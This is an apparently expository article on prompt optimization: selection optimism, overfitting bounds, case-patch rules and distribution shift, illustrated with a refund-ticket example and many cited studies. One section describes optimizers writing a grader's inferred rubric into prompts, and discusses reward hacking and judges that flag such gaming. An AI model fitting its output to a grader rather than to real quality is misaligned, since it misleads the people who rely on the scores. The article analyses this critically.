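Each factor is a winner's score, so the product accumulates the selection optimism of every cycle. Only two of the seven improvements were statistically convincing individually. Zhu and colleagues corrected each one by pulling it towards the average effect of all 19 prompts they had tested, μ, which was 1.02%:

corrected gain = μ + h² × (measured gain − μ)

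They estimated that the prompts' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88 points, while the measurement noise averaged 3.05 points. The noise varied between tests, so each test had its own h². The first cycle's gain of 5.9% had a standard error of 5 points and an h² of 0.12, so the correction reduced it to 1.6%. The last cycle's gain fell from 6.5% to 2.5%. Compounding the corrected gains gives a total gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A separate correction that simulated the selection process gave 11.1%.

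More than half of the chained gain was therefore probably luck, although some of it was very likely real. The corrected figure relies on a spread estimated from only 19 prompts, and its interval ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Nobody could measure the total gain directly, because the company kept no group of users on the original prompt throughout. Its policy was not to leave people on a prompt it strongly believed to be worse. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, since the app was changing in other ways too.

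### How far proposing and selecting can go

Selection inflates scores, but it also seems to produce much of the real improvement. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests an optimizer that does little besides selection. Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS) generates prompts from examples much as APE does, scores each on 15 to 50 validation examples and keeps the best. It doesn't analyse mistakes or edit earlier prompts. Over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, DCPS and GEPA both averaged 61.14% test accuracy, but DCPS used fewer than half as many model runs.

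The exact tie is partly a coincidence. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA, which tests multi-step question answering, and by almost 5 on a mathematics benchmark. DCPS led by 5 points on HoVer, a fact-checking task, and by 4 on a task about protecting private information. Each figure comes from a single run. Chen also extended the DCPS search on HoVer to match GEPA's budget after a shorter search had reached only 45.67%. With that earlier result, DCPS's average would have been 59.6%. The audit shows that a simple search can get close to an elaborate one on average, but it can't establish which is better.

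Chen's validation scores were far too high. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the chosen prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test set. On AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 80% and 48%. Chen describes this as a winner's-curse effect that worsens with small validation sets, but choosing the highest-scoring prompt is unlikely to explain IFBench's 45-point gap by itself. With 15 examples, the smallest validation set Chen used, the score of a prompt with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 13 points. IFBench's budget allowed at most 38 candidates with a set that small, and the best of 38 equally good prompts would score about 28 points above its true accuracy. The validation examples were probably also easier than the test examples.

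The choice of examples in the set can matter as much as their number. On AIME-2025 with another model, Qwen3-8B, the prompt that Chen chose using the first 15 validation problems scored 73.3% on those problems and 46.0% on the test set. A prompt chosen using 15 randomly drawn problems scored 66.7% on those problems and 55.3% on the test set. On the mathematics benchmark, tripling the search budget raised the validation score and lowered the test score.

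Selection optimism also affects the test scores in another part of the audit. Chen compared a version of DCPS with StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Following StablePrompt's procedure, Chen tested the five prompts with the highest training scores and reported the best test score, averaged over three runs. If the five prompts are equally good and each has 3 points of individual error on the test set, this procedure adds about 3.5 points to the reported score.

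Chen calls the procedure optimistic but argues that the comparison is fair because both methods benefit. That is true if the scores of each method's five finalists vary by a similar amount, but a method with more varied finalists has more to gain from choosing on the test set. The two methods were within half a point of each other on text classification, while reinforcement learning led by about two points on general-knowledge questions and open-ended generation.

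### Whether short prompts can overfit

There is a serious argument that prompts should overfit very little, because a prompt is a short piece of text, while a neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, enough to memorise its training examples. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), using CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. They built each description one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that most improved training accuracy.

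Despite this greedy search, the error rate on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, was 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on the test images. When the researchers gave some of the training images random labels, training and test accuracy fell together. The search could not find descriptions that memorised the wrong labels.

The mathematical explanation is a limit on how far a prompt's slice score can exceed its true accuracy. For one prompt chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. A search considers many prompts, so the proof allows a total chance of error δ and divides it among all possible texts. More natural texts get larger shares. If a language model assigns the prompt a probability P, its share is δP, and setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP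 gives:

gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The term ln(1/P) is the prompt's description length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit holds for every prompt at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however many the developer tried. The only condition is that P not depend on the scored examples. Akinwande and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the formula.

If the language model gives each token of a 20-token prompt a probability of about 1 in 20, each token takes about 3 nats to describe, and the prompt's description length is about 60 nats. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.06 for 10,000 examples, which is a useful guarantee. For 50 examples the bound is 0.79, so a prompt that scores 90% on the shop's tickets is only guaranteed a true accuracy of at least 11%.

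The formula gives a worst-case limit, so a 79-point gap isn't necessarily likely. Selection optimism, by contrast, is an average, and it came to nearly 8 points in the shop example. If the developer had written all 40 candidates before looking at the tickets, each could have a share of 1/40 and the limit would fall to 0.26, which is still too loose to be much use.

Short descriptions do overfit when examples are scarce. In Akinwande and colleagues' own experiments with 20 training images per class, the error rose from 2.0% on the training set to 13.8% on the test set for CIFAR-10, and from 15.6% to 36.7% for CIFAR-100.

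Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, got a tighter limit on the error rate by telling the language model what the task was before using it to score how natural a prompt sounded. With 150 to 300 examples from a hate speech detection task, their best limit guaranteed an error rate below 47%, while the measured test error was 11%. They consider this progress because earlier versions guaranteed nothing with fewer than about 1,000 examples, but the limit is still too weak to use as a safety margin.

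The same experiment gives some support for preferring short prompts. A search for accuracy alone produced a question of 30-odd words with a description length of 83 nats, whose error was 8.7% in training and 14.1% in testing. A search that also penalised description length produced "Is this hate speech?", at 17 nats, whose error was 13.1% in training and 11.2% in testing. The long prompt did worse in testing despite its lower training error, though Madras and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

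Modern optimizers often produce much longer prompts, which weakens the original argument. In Chen's audit, GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA had 2,105 tokens. At 3 nats a token, the limit on its gap would be 0.56 even with 10,000 examples. The limit also applies only to new examples from the same source, however short the prompt is.

### Why ImageNet survived years of reuse

OPRO, an early prompt optimizer, shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for better ones. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports that OPRO's training accuracies were often 5% to 20% higher than its test accuracies. OPRO's developers set aside no validation examples by default. They argue that overfitting does little harm if every candidate overfits by a similar amount, because the best candidate in training is then also the best in testing. When they did set some examples aside, validation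 accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy.

Overfitting that affects all candidates equally is a shared error in the formula, so the argument is right for that kind of overfitting. It works best early in a search, when candidates differ a lot in quality. Later, the remaining candidates may differ by less than their individual errors, as in the shop example, and the ranking becomes mostly luck.

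ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, gives a stronger reason to be hopeful. For years, researchers compared models on the same 50,000 images and built on whichever did best, which should have produced a lot of selection optimism. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested the old models on newly collected images. Accuracy was lower, by about 3% on one version of the new set. But improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones without diminishing returns, which would not have happened if the later models had only adapted to the old test set. This rules out the most dangerous kind of overfitting to a reused test set, but not every kind.

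One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that image classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures, so testing another one adds less chance of a lucky score than testing an unrelated model would. High accuracy also helps, because it leaves less room for scores to vary by chance.

Candidate prompts are often similar too, and the shop example already accounts for this by assuming that two candidates differ on only 8 of 50 tickets. But at the same rate of disagreement, the individual error is 0.13 points on 50,000 images, compared with 4 points on 50 tickets. The best of 1,000 equally good models would therefore score about 0.4 points above the average on ImageNet, where models have improved by many points over the years. The best of 1,000 equally good prompts would score 13 points above the average on the shop's slice.

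## How slice-specific rules get into a prompt

Luck can inflate the score of any prompt, even one whose author never saw the tuning examples. But most optimizers also read the failed examples and write new instructions to fix them. Some of these instructions are case patches, which fix a few tuning examples and apply to little else. A prompt full of case patches can score high without luck, because it does handle those examples better.

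### From a failed ticket to a rule

Suppose a customer tells the shop that a $6 vase arrived cracked. The experienced employee refunds the money and lets the customer keep the vase, but the assistant asks for it back. An optimizer that reads this failure could add a rule that refunded customers may keep cracked vases, that they may keep anything damaged, or that they may keep damaged goods worth less than the return postage. Any of these rules would correct the assistant's answer on this ticket. The vase rule will almost never apply again, while the rule about all damaged goods would make the shop refund a laptop with a scratched lid and let the customer keep it. Unless the rules lead to different answers on another of the 50 tickets, they all get the same slice score.

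The optimizer often has only a few errors to work from. ProTeGi shows its model four at a time, and GEPA usually uses about three. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such small samples lead an optimizer to treat symptoms and accumulate redundant rules. If one kind of mistake accounts for a tenth of all failures, a random sample of three failures will miss it 73% of the time, while a one-off mistake that happens to be sampled makes up a third of what the optimizer sees.

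Once a patch is in the prompt, it tends to stay. Fixing one ticket out of 50 raises the slice score by 2 points. If only one refund ticket in a thousand is like it, the patch adds at most 0.1 points in live use. But deleting the patch would lower the slice score by 2 points, so a search that keeps only improvements will reject the deletion.

The instructions that developers give their optimizers can add to the problem. Zhu and colleagues told SAGE's prompt-writing agent to add concrete "if X then Y" rules and keep every existing rule, but also to avoid bloat. On FiNER, the financial labelling task, SAGE's prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it accumulated rules for telling similar terms apart. The prompts from the two simpler optimizers levelled off at around 3,000 tokens and did about as well on the test set. But on AppWorld, SAGE produced the shortest prompts of the three, at about 1,500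 tokens, so these instructions don't always lead to long prompts.

*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) similarly instructs its optimizer to build on the existing prompt each round. It forbids copying test inputs or answers into the prompt, but also tells the optimizer that more specific strategies will generalize better. The ban prevents the crudest kind of memorising, but it would not exclude the vase rule, which states a procedure without quoting any ticket.

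Some of the padding in a long prompt is general advice. For example, Liu and colleagues show a prompt that GEPA generated for classifying the sentiment of tweets. It includes reminders to watch for negation, consider emoji and double-check ambiguous cases, plus a note that "not bad" is positive. The prompt from their optimizer, ESPO, was 40% shorter and scored 74.8% on 500 test tweets, compared with 68.6% for GEPA's. It dropped most of the general reminders but kept the rule about "not bad".

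### Length and scope

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call the harmful version of this process prompt distributional overfitting. They compare a prompt's loss, which for right-or-wrong tasks is its error rate, on the tuning examples and on inputs of a different kind:

gap = loss on other inputs − loss on tuning examples

A prompt overfits in this sense if tuning lowers its loss on the tuning examples but widens the gap. Such a prompt can still do well on held-out examples from the same source.

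Under this definition, a prompt can count as overfitted even if it improves results everywhere. For example, if tuning cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% on the tuning examples and from 40% to 35% elsewhere, the gap grows from 20 points to 25. An operator will care more about whether the tuned prompt does worse elsewhere than the original did.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the difference between good and bad rules with a task of counting objects. Their broad rule has the model list each item before giving the total, which helps with any input. Their narrow rule has it count tomatoes as vegetables rather than fruits, which matters only when there are tomatoes. They define a rule's scope as its average relevance, from 0 to 1, across all the inputs the task could produce, including harder and differently worded ones. A prompt's inefficiency is then:

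inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

Suppose the shop's prompt has 60 tokens and three rules with scopes of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The average scope is 0.9, so the inefficiency is 60 × (1 − 0.9) = 6. The optimizer then adds four case patches, each with 20 tokens and a scope of 0.02. The prompt now has 140 tokens and an average scope of 2.78/7, or about 0.4. Its inefficiency is about 140 × (1 − 0.4) = 84, which is 14 times as high as before, although the prompt is only about 2.3 times as long.

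The formula is more a way of thinking about prompts than a measurement, since nobody can calculate a rule's relevance to every possible input, and Fu and colleagues don't try. It also misses some problems. A page of reminders to be careful would have an inefficiency of zero, because each one applies to every input. The rule about damaged goods looks better by this measure than the rule about vases because it applies more widely, but it would cost the shop far more.

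### Filtering out case patches

TextReg tries to control both length and scope during tuning, by adding three steps to a loop like TextGrad's.

1. Before any rewriting, a language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, case patches and changes of style, and discards everything but the general rules. To help it decide, TextReg keeps a list of the rules it has accepted so far, with a count of how often each has come up. A correction that recurs on different examples is more likely to be general.
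2. After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the model writes advice on shortening it. If the new rules seem narrower than the old ones, it writes advice on generalising or removing them.
3. The next rewrite takes account of both the corrections and this advice. If the two conflict and no wording can satisfy both, the correction wins.

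*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes another remedy, which adds examples instead of filtering rules. Its optimizer, Forge, stores a general description of each kind of failure and the runs where it occurred. It then writes new examples that vary the circumstances, to find out when the failed behaviour should and shouldn't occur. For the shop, these might be tickets about a cracked mug, a cracked laptop and a vase that arrived late. The three possible rules for the vase ticket would then get different scores, provided someone at the shop could supply the right decisions for the invented tickets.

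### Harder tasks and other models

To test TextReg, Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on three tasks: ordering three objects from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and solving the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They then tried the prompts on the same two puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. They compared TextReg with two other optimizers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, and with a plain instruction to think step by step. REVOLVE is similar to TextGrad but also tracks how the model's answers change between rounds. They ran each optimizer four times with different random seeds and 36 training examples per run. They used one small Qwen model to answer the questions during tuning and tested the prompts on four other small models.

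The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the four, Phi-3.5-Mini.

| Test task | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 57.0 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 50.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 89.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| SVAMP | 90.4 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
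| MultiArith | 97.0 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

Tuning had its worst results on Phi-3.5-Mini, where REVOLVE's prompts did worse than the plain prompt on all six tasks and TextGrad's did worse on five. TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, on ordering five objects, but it beat the plain prompt there by only 0.9 points, so most of that gain came from avoiding the damage TextGrad had done. TextReg also did worse than the plain prompt on both arithmetic sets. Across all 24 combinations of model and task, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain one in 14 and TextReg's in two.

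On held-out questions about tracking three objects, using the model they were tuned with, TextGrad's prompts scored 89.8% and TextReg's scored 86.0%. With five objects, TextReg's prompts scored 9 points higher than TextGrad's, averaged over the four test models. An operator who looked only at the held-out three-object scores would have picked TextGrad's prompts, which did worse on the harder puzzles. The shop does the same when it picks prompt A for its refund score.

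The main test changed the tasks and the model at the same time, so these results don't show how much of the harm came from narrow rules. A prompt could fail on Phi-3.5-Mini because its rules suited three-object puzzles or because its wording suited Qwen. Fu and colleagues ran a small check on tracking seven objects, using the same model for tuning and testing. With Llama-3-8B, TextReg's lead over TextGrad shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. With Phi-3.5-Mini, REVOLVE's prompts scored 90.9%, slightly better than the plain prompt, whereas in the main test they scored slightly worse. The change of model therefore seems to account for a good part of the damage on this task, though one task isn't enough to tell whether the same is true of the others.

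TextReg also makes about twice as many calls as TextGrad to the model that writes the prompts. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad use the extra calls to choose among eight rewrites at each step, its average score on the four harder puzzles rose from 53.3% to 57.9%. TextReg averaged 60.2%, so the extra calls alone closed two-thirds of the gap.

Shortening prompts is not enough to make them more accurate. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over twelve steps, while their accuracy on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two models, fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. But REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens against 160) and less accurate (43.9% against 47.0%). When Liu and colleagues capped the length of GEPA's prompts, the prompts became 38% shorter, but average accuracy over seven benchmarks hardly changed, and on HotpotQA it fell by 4.2 points. They think the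 cap made GEPA remove useful rules along with redundant ones.

### The same edit on different tasks

Even a rule that applies to every input can help with one task and hurt another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such differences in the logs of three optimization frameworks, which contained about 20,000 comparisons between a prompt and its next revision. Their main analysis used the 2,095 comparisons from DSPy. GPT-4o rated the prompts on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant material. Gong and Wen then compared how accuracy changed after edits that raised a feature and after edits that didn't, weighting the data so that the prompts in the two groups were similar before the edits.

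They ran 60 tests, one for each of 12 features in each of five groups of tasks. Eleven passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with about three expected by chance alone, and two survived a correction for the number of tests. Edits that added redundant or irrelevant material were associated with a change in accuracy 6.0 points lower than that of other edits, and edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning with a change 6.2 points higher. However, both results come from a single benchmark, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Both associations were reversed on commonsense questions, but those results did not survive the correction.

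A second analysis searched the inserted text for certain kinds of phrase, and two of its 15 tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a 10.3-point disadvantage on mathematics, and instructions to be brief with an 8.3-point disadvantage on logic puzzles. The mathematics result depends mostly on one dataset, MultiArith, and the mathematics prompts were already about 97% accurate, so they had almost no room to improve. An optimizer may also add reminders mainly when a prompt is already performing poorly, in which case the reminders would be associated with poor results without causing them.

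The remaining 17,708 comparisons, from TextGrad and GEPA, served only as a rough check on the direction of these patterns. In both sets of data, adding words was associated with gains on the last-letters task and losses on multi-step reasoning questions. In the DSPy data, one dataset about dates seems to account for the losses. The gains on the last-letters task also seem to conflict with the finding that irrelevant material does harm there, since Gong and Wen use word count as a proxy for it.

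The study therefore gives stronger evidence that an edit's effect depends on the task than that any particular kind of edit is bad. It also tracks each prompt only on the task the optimizer was tuning it for. But an operator who uses one prompt for several scenarios faces the same dependence on the task within a single product. An instruction to keep replies short might suit customers asking where their parcel is but make answers worse for those disputing a refund.

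### Rules that fit the grader

An optimizer can also fit the prompt to the grader. Many graders use a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. An optimizer that receives the marks for each criterion can infer the rubric from the failures and write it into the prompt.

Yang and Li (2026) give an example in *Compile as Hypothesis*, a study in which most prompt optimizers gained nothing on strong models. They used the optimizer GEPA to tune a prompt for GPT-6 on a financial analysis task. GEPA added a section of style rules that required a summary in one of two templates, named the exact metrics to list and warned that violations would score zero. It had reconstructed these criteria from the feedback on failed answers. To test how much the rules mattered, Yang and Li deleted the section and scored the prompt again.

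| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.7039 |
| GEPA's prompt without the style rules | 0.8092 |
| GEPA's full prompt | 0.8441 |

The full prompt scored 0.140 higher than the untouched one. The style rules account for 0.035 of that gain, or a quarter, and the rest of the rewriting, which clarified accounting terms and the order of calculations, accounts for 0.105. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and Li give GEPA's score on this task as 0.8914, which would make the gain 0.188. They don't explain the difference, but the 0.140 gain and its breakdown both depend on the lower score. If the style rules still added 0.035 in the higher-scoring evaluation, their share would be 19%.

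Both shares are rough estimates. Yang and Li's standard set-up uses 20 test cases and one run, so a single case going from no marks to full marks would change the score by more than the 0.035 difference.

It's also debatable whether the style rules count as cheating. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for behaviour that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. Yang and Li did not test whether the summaries became worse for a reader. If the company's analysts want one of those two templates, GEPA found a requirement that should have been in the prompt from the start. If the templates only made automatic grading easier, the rules will be useless or harmful with real clients.

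*PrefPO* (2026) ran into the same ambiguity when it used a language model to flag prompts that gamed their grading criteria. The judge flagged 86% of the prompts tuned by TextGrad, 37% of those tuned by PrefPO, the paper's own optimizer, and 12.8% of the original prompts. One of the original prompts asked for startup ideas for developing regions and specified that the answer be in English. The judge flagged this as an unnecessary restriction because the grading criteria did not mention language. Such false alarms are far too few to explain the difference between TextGrad and the original prompts, but they make a flag on any one prompt weak evidence.

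Suppose the shop's grader gave an extra mark to replies that quote the order number. The optimizer would soon add a rule to quote it in every reply. The rule does no harm on refund tickets, which all come with an order record. But a customer who has lost a password may have no order, and the assistant might then ask for a number that doesn't exist or make one up.

### When a specific rule is right

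Some narrow rules belong in the prompt because they state facts that the model has no other way of knowing. If the shop exchanges sale items but never refunds them, that rule may apply to only one ticket in a hundred, but it will be just as correct for next month's tickets as for the ones in the slice. Rules about the format of an answer also belong in the prompt if other software has to read it. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model Qwen3-32B scored 15% on grade-school mathematics with the starting prompt, largely because its answers were in the wrong format. ESPO's prompt corrected the format and brought the score to 91.4%.

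One of ESPO's strategies for writing candidate prompts extracts facts about the subject from failed examples and adds them to the prompt. In the first round, it produced the best candidates on two of the seven benchmarks, HoVer and the task about protecting private information. Those rankings used only 30 validation examples, so they are weak evidence. SAGE's 12,000-token prompt for FiNER is better evidence. It may have been longer than necessary, but the model's test accuracy was almost 6 points higher with it than without tuning. Financial labels follow conventions that a model can easily get wrong, and the same conventions apply to the test examples.

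Adding facts to a prompt helps less when every input needs a different fact. Yang and Li used GEPA to tune a prompt on very hard exam questions, and it added rules about chemical notation and approximations in physics without improving accuracy on new questions. An operator can still use a prompt to supply missing knowledge that fits in a paragraph, such as a refund policy, so Yang and Li's conclusion that prompts can't make up for missing knowledge is too broad. But it is a fair warning against trying to teach a subject through a list of corrections.

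A filter for case patches can throw out rules of this kind. TextReg gives more weight to a correction that has come up before, and it uses only 36 training examples. A policy that affects one ticket in a hundred has a 5% chance of appearing in two or more of those examples. One failed ticket isn't enough to distinguish the rule about sale items from the rule about vases, but an employee who knows the shop's returns policy could tell at once which to keep.

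## What happens to tuned prompts when the inputs change

The shop's 50 refund tickets come from one inbox, one period and one model. Next year's tickets will differ, and a rule that worked on the slice may stop helping or start to do harm. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used for tuning and those seen in deployment, and it takes several forms.

| What changes | Example at the shop | How a tuned prompt could fail |
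|---|---|---|
| Topics or users | The shop starts selling furniture | Its rules on return postage make no sense for a sofa |
| Proportions of answers | After Christmas, 80% of refund requests are valid instead of 50% | It is too suspicious of customers |
| Difficulty | One ticket covers three items and a voucher | Its rules assume one item per order |
| Answer format | The shop now wants a refund amount, not a yes or no | It still demands a yes or no |
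| Model | The provider retires the old model | It corrects habits that the new model doesn't have |

A new model doesn't change the inputs, but the table includes it because a slice score measures how well a prompt worked with one particular model.

### A lower score or a different winner

If January's tickets are harder and every prompt loses 15 points, the shop's tuned prompt is still the best it has. The assistant may no longer be good enough to work unsupervised, but switching to another candidate would not help. The tuned prompt becomes the wrong choice only if a rejected candidate or the original prompt now does better.

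A change in the mix of inputs can change which prompt ranks best, even if each prompt handles each type of input as before. Suppose a strict prompt approves 80% of valid refund requests and refuses 95% of invalid ones, while a lenient prompt approves 92% of valid requests and refuses 78% of invalid ones. With equal numbers of valid and invalid requests, the strict prompt is more accurate overall, at 87.5% versus 85.0%. If 80% of requests are valid, the lenient prompt is more accurate, at 89.2% versus 83.0%.

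Li and colleagues ran an early systematic test of tuned prompts under distribution shift. Using 16 datasets from six language tasks, they tuned prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo on each dataset with APE and tested them on the other datasets for the same task. They repeated the tuning five times with different samples. For sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive, negative or neutral), each run used 36 examples to write prompts and 36 to choose among them. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over the five runs.

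| Tuned on | Yelp (local businesses) | Flipkart (online shopping) | IMDB (films) | Amazon (products) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.7 ± 0.7 | 78.4 ± 1.9 | 87.1 ± 1.9 | 88.4 ± 1.9 |
| Flipkart | 69.1 ± 8.7 | 85.1 ± 2.9 | 85.2 ± 9.4 | 85.9 ± 12.5 |
| IMDB | 71.1 ± 8.2 | 76.9 ± 13.4 | 91.9 ± 0.9 | 90.4 ± 5.2 |
| Amazon | 75.5 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.1 | 91.5 ± 0.8 | 93.5 ± 1.4 |

The Flipkart prompts lost 16.0 points when they moved to Yelp. But even prompts tuned on Yelp scored only 79.7% there, which suggests that Yelp reviews are harder to classify. The loss therefore has two parts:

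total loss = (85.1 − 79.7) + (79.7 − 69.1) = 5.4 + 10.6

Of the points the Flipkart prompts lost on Yelp, 5.4 reflect harder reviews and 10.6 come from using prompts tuned elsewhere. The Amazon prompts lost more when moved to Yelp, 18.0 points, but 13.8 of those reflect harder reviews and only 4.2 the choice of prompt. The two sets of prompts scored almost the same on Flipkart, but on Yelp, Amazon's came second and Flipkart's came last. A rising score can also be misleading. The Yelp prompts scored almost 9 points higher on Amazon than on Yelp, but still 5 points lower than prompts tuned on Amazon.

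Prompts tuned on Flipkart in different runs scored about the same on that dataset, but their scores on Amazon had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Some transferred well and others badly, and their Flipkart scores were little help in predicting which would transfer well. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers diverged in the same way on pixelated photographs.

The wording of the prompts explains some of the failures. The best Flipkart prompt specified a "binary classification" into positive or negative, although some Flipkart reviews are neutral. If neutral reviews make up 5% of one collection and 20% of another, that instruction lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on the first and 20 on the second.

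Scores fell most when the answer format changed. DROP is a set of questions about short passages, some with numerical answers and others with a word or phrase from the text. Prompts tuned on the numerical questions had an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, of 20.1 on the text questions, compared with 63.1 for prompts tuned on the text questions. The best numerical prompt asked for "a numerical value", so it was bound to fail when the answer was a name. The text prompts asked for a word or phrase, which can also be a number, and they scored higher than the numerical prompts even on numerical questions (57.7 compared with 51.9).

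### When tuning elsewhere did no harm

In three of the six tasks, Li and colleagues found that prompts tuned on a different dataset scored within 8 points of prompts tuned on the test dataset's own examples. One of these tasks was natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another. On ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool language models, prompts tuned on the standard dataset MNLI scored 45.4%, and prompts tuned on ANLI itself scored 46.0%. On HANS, which was also designed to fool models, the gap was 1.2 points.

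A small gap like this can mean that prompts transfer well, or only that their wording hardly matters. The second explanation is plausible for ANLI, because guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, and even the native prompts scored only slightly higher. On such a task, an operator risks little by using a transferred prompt, but tuning one would also improve accuracy very little.

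Some transferred prompts beat the native ones. On SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, prompts tuned on the science questions of OpenbookQA scored 79.9%, while native prompts scored 75.6%. The OpenbookQA prompts also did slightly better than the native ones on PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. In the other direction, SocialIQA prompts scored 71.2% on OpenbookQA, almost 9 points below the native ones. A native prompt is only the best of the few that one search found, so tuning on another dataset can easily produce a better one.

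### Similar data, varied data and unlabelled inputs

To find out when prompts transfer, Li and colleagues measured how far apart the datasets were. For the proportions of answers they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P(y) is the share of answer y in the tuning data and Q(y) its share in the new data:

divergence = sum over answers y of P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two datasets' answer proportions is zero when the proportions match. For the shop's change from 50% valid requests to 80%, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22. The similarity measure for inputs is the correlation between the datasets' rankings of words by frequency. In sentiment analysis, the most similar source dataset by these measures gave the best transferred prompt for all four datasets. But the answer proportions did not help on the common-sense questions, and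 neither measure could predict the size of a loss across different tasks. A shop could use these measures to choose which of its old ticket collections to tune on for a new product line, but not to forecast the new accuracy.

Variety in the dataset also seems to help. OpenbookQA contains 51% of the distinct words in SocialIQA, while SocialIQA contains only 38% of those in OpenbookQA. Li and colleagues think a varied dataset leads to broader prompts because it already includes many of the patterns found in other datasets. This is a reasonable guess, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

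Their remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), is designed for the usual case where an operator has plenty of new inputs but no correct answers for them. The shop, for example, has thousands of password tickets that no employee has graded. GPO works in three steps.

1. It generates several prompts from different parts of the labelled data.
2. Each prompt answers the unlabelled inputs. GPO takes the most common answer to each as its label, and keeps the input only if enough prompts agree (five of six in most of the experiments).
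3. It mixes these examples with the original ones in equal numbers and runs APE on the mixture.

| Tuned on → tested on | APE | APE shown unlabelled inputs | GPO | Native prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Flipkart | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA → OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP numbers → text | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

GPO improved on APE every time and lost almost nothing on the original data. However, most of the gain in the first two rows came from showing APE some of the new inputs, which is much easier to do. The third row shows the weakness of labelling by agreement. The prompts were all tuned on numerical answers, and only 3.7% of the labels they agreed on for the text questions were correct. A plain human-written prompt scored 37.1 on those questions, 9 points more than GPO's.

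### Tuning on two questions

In experiments with newer models, a larger and more varied slice has not always produced a better prompt. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write system prompts for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training on all 30 AIME problems from 2024 did not improve results, but training on two of them produced a prompt that improved results on later AIME contests and on HMMT, another mathematics competition.

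| Problems used for tuning | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Numbers 1 and 23 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Numbers 17 and 27 | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Number 23 only | 47.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Number 25 only | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

Gao and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance in measured scores into two parts, much as Hu and Tang do. The first comes from randomness in the model's answers and is inversely proportional to the total number of answers. The second comes from real differences between prompts on the chosen problems. On AIME, this second part also shrinks as problems are added, because different prompts do better on different problems. If one prompt solves problem X 90% of the time and problem Y 30% of the time, and another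 does the reverse, they differ by 60 points on each problem but have the same average across both. With all 30 problems, the remaining differences were too small for the optimizer to detect. Their method, p1, therefore picks the problems on which candidate prompts differ most.

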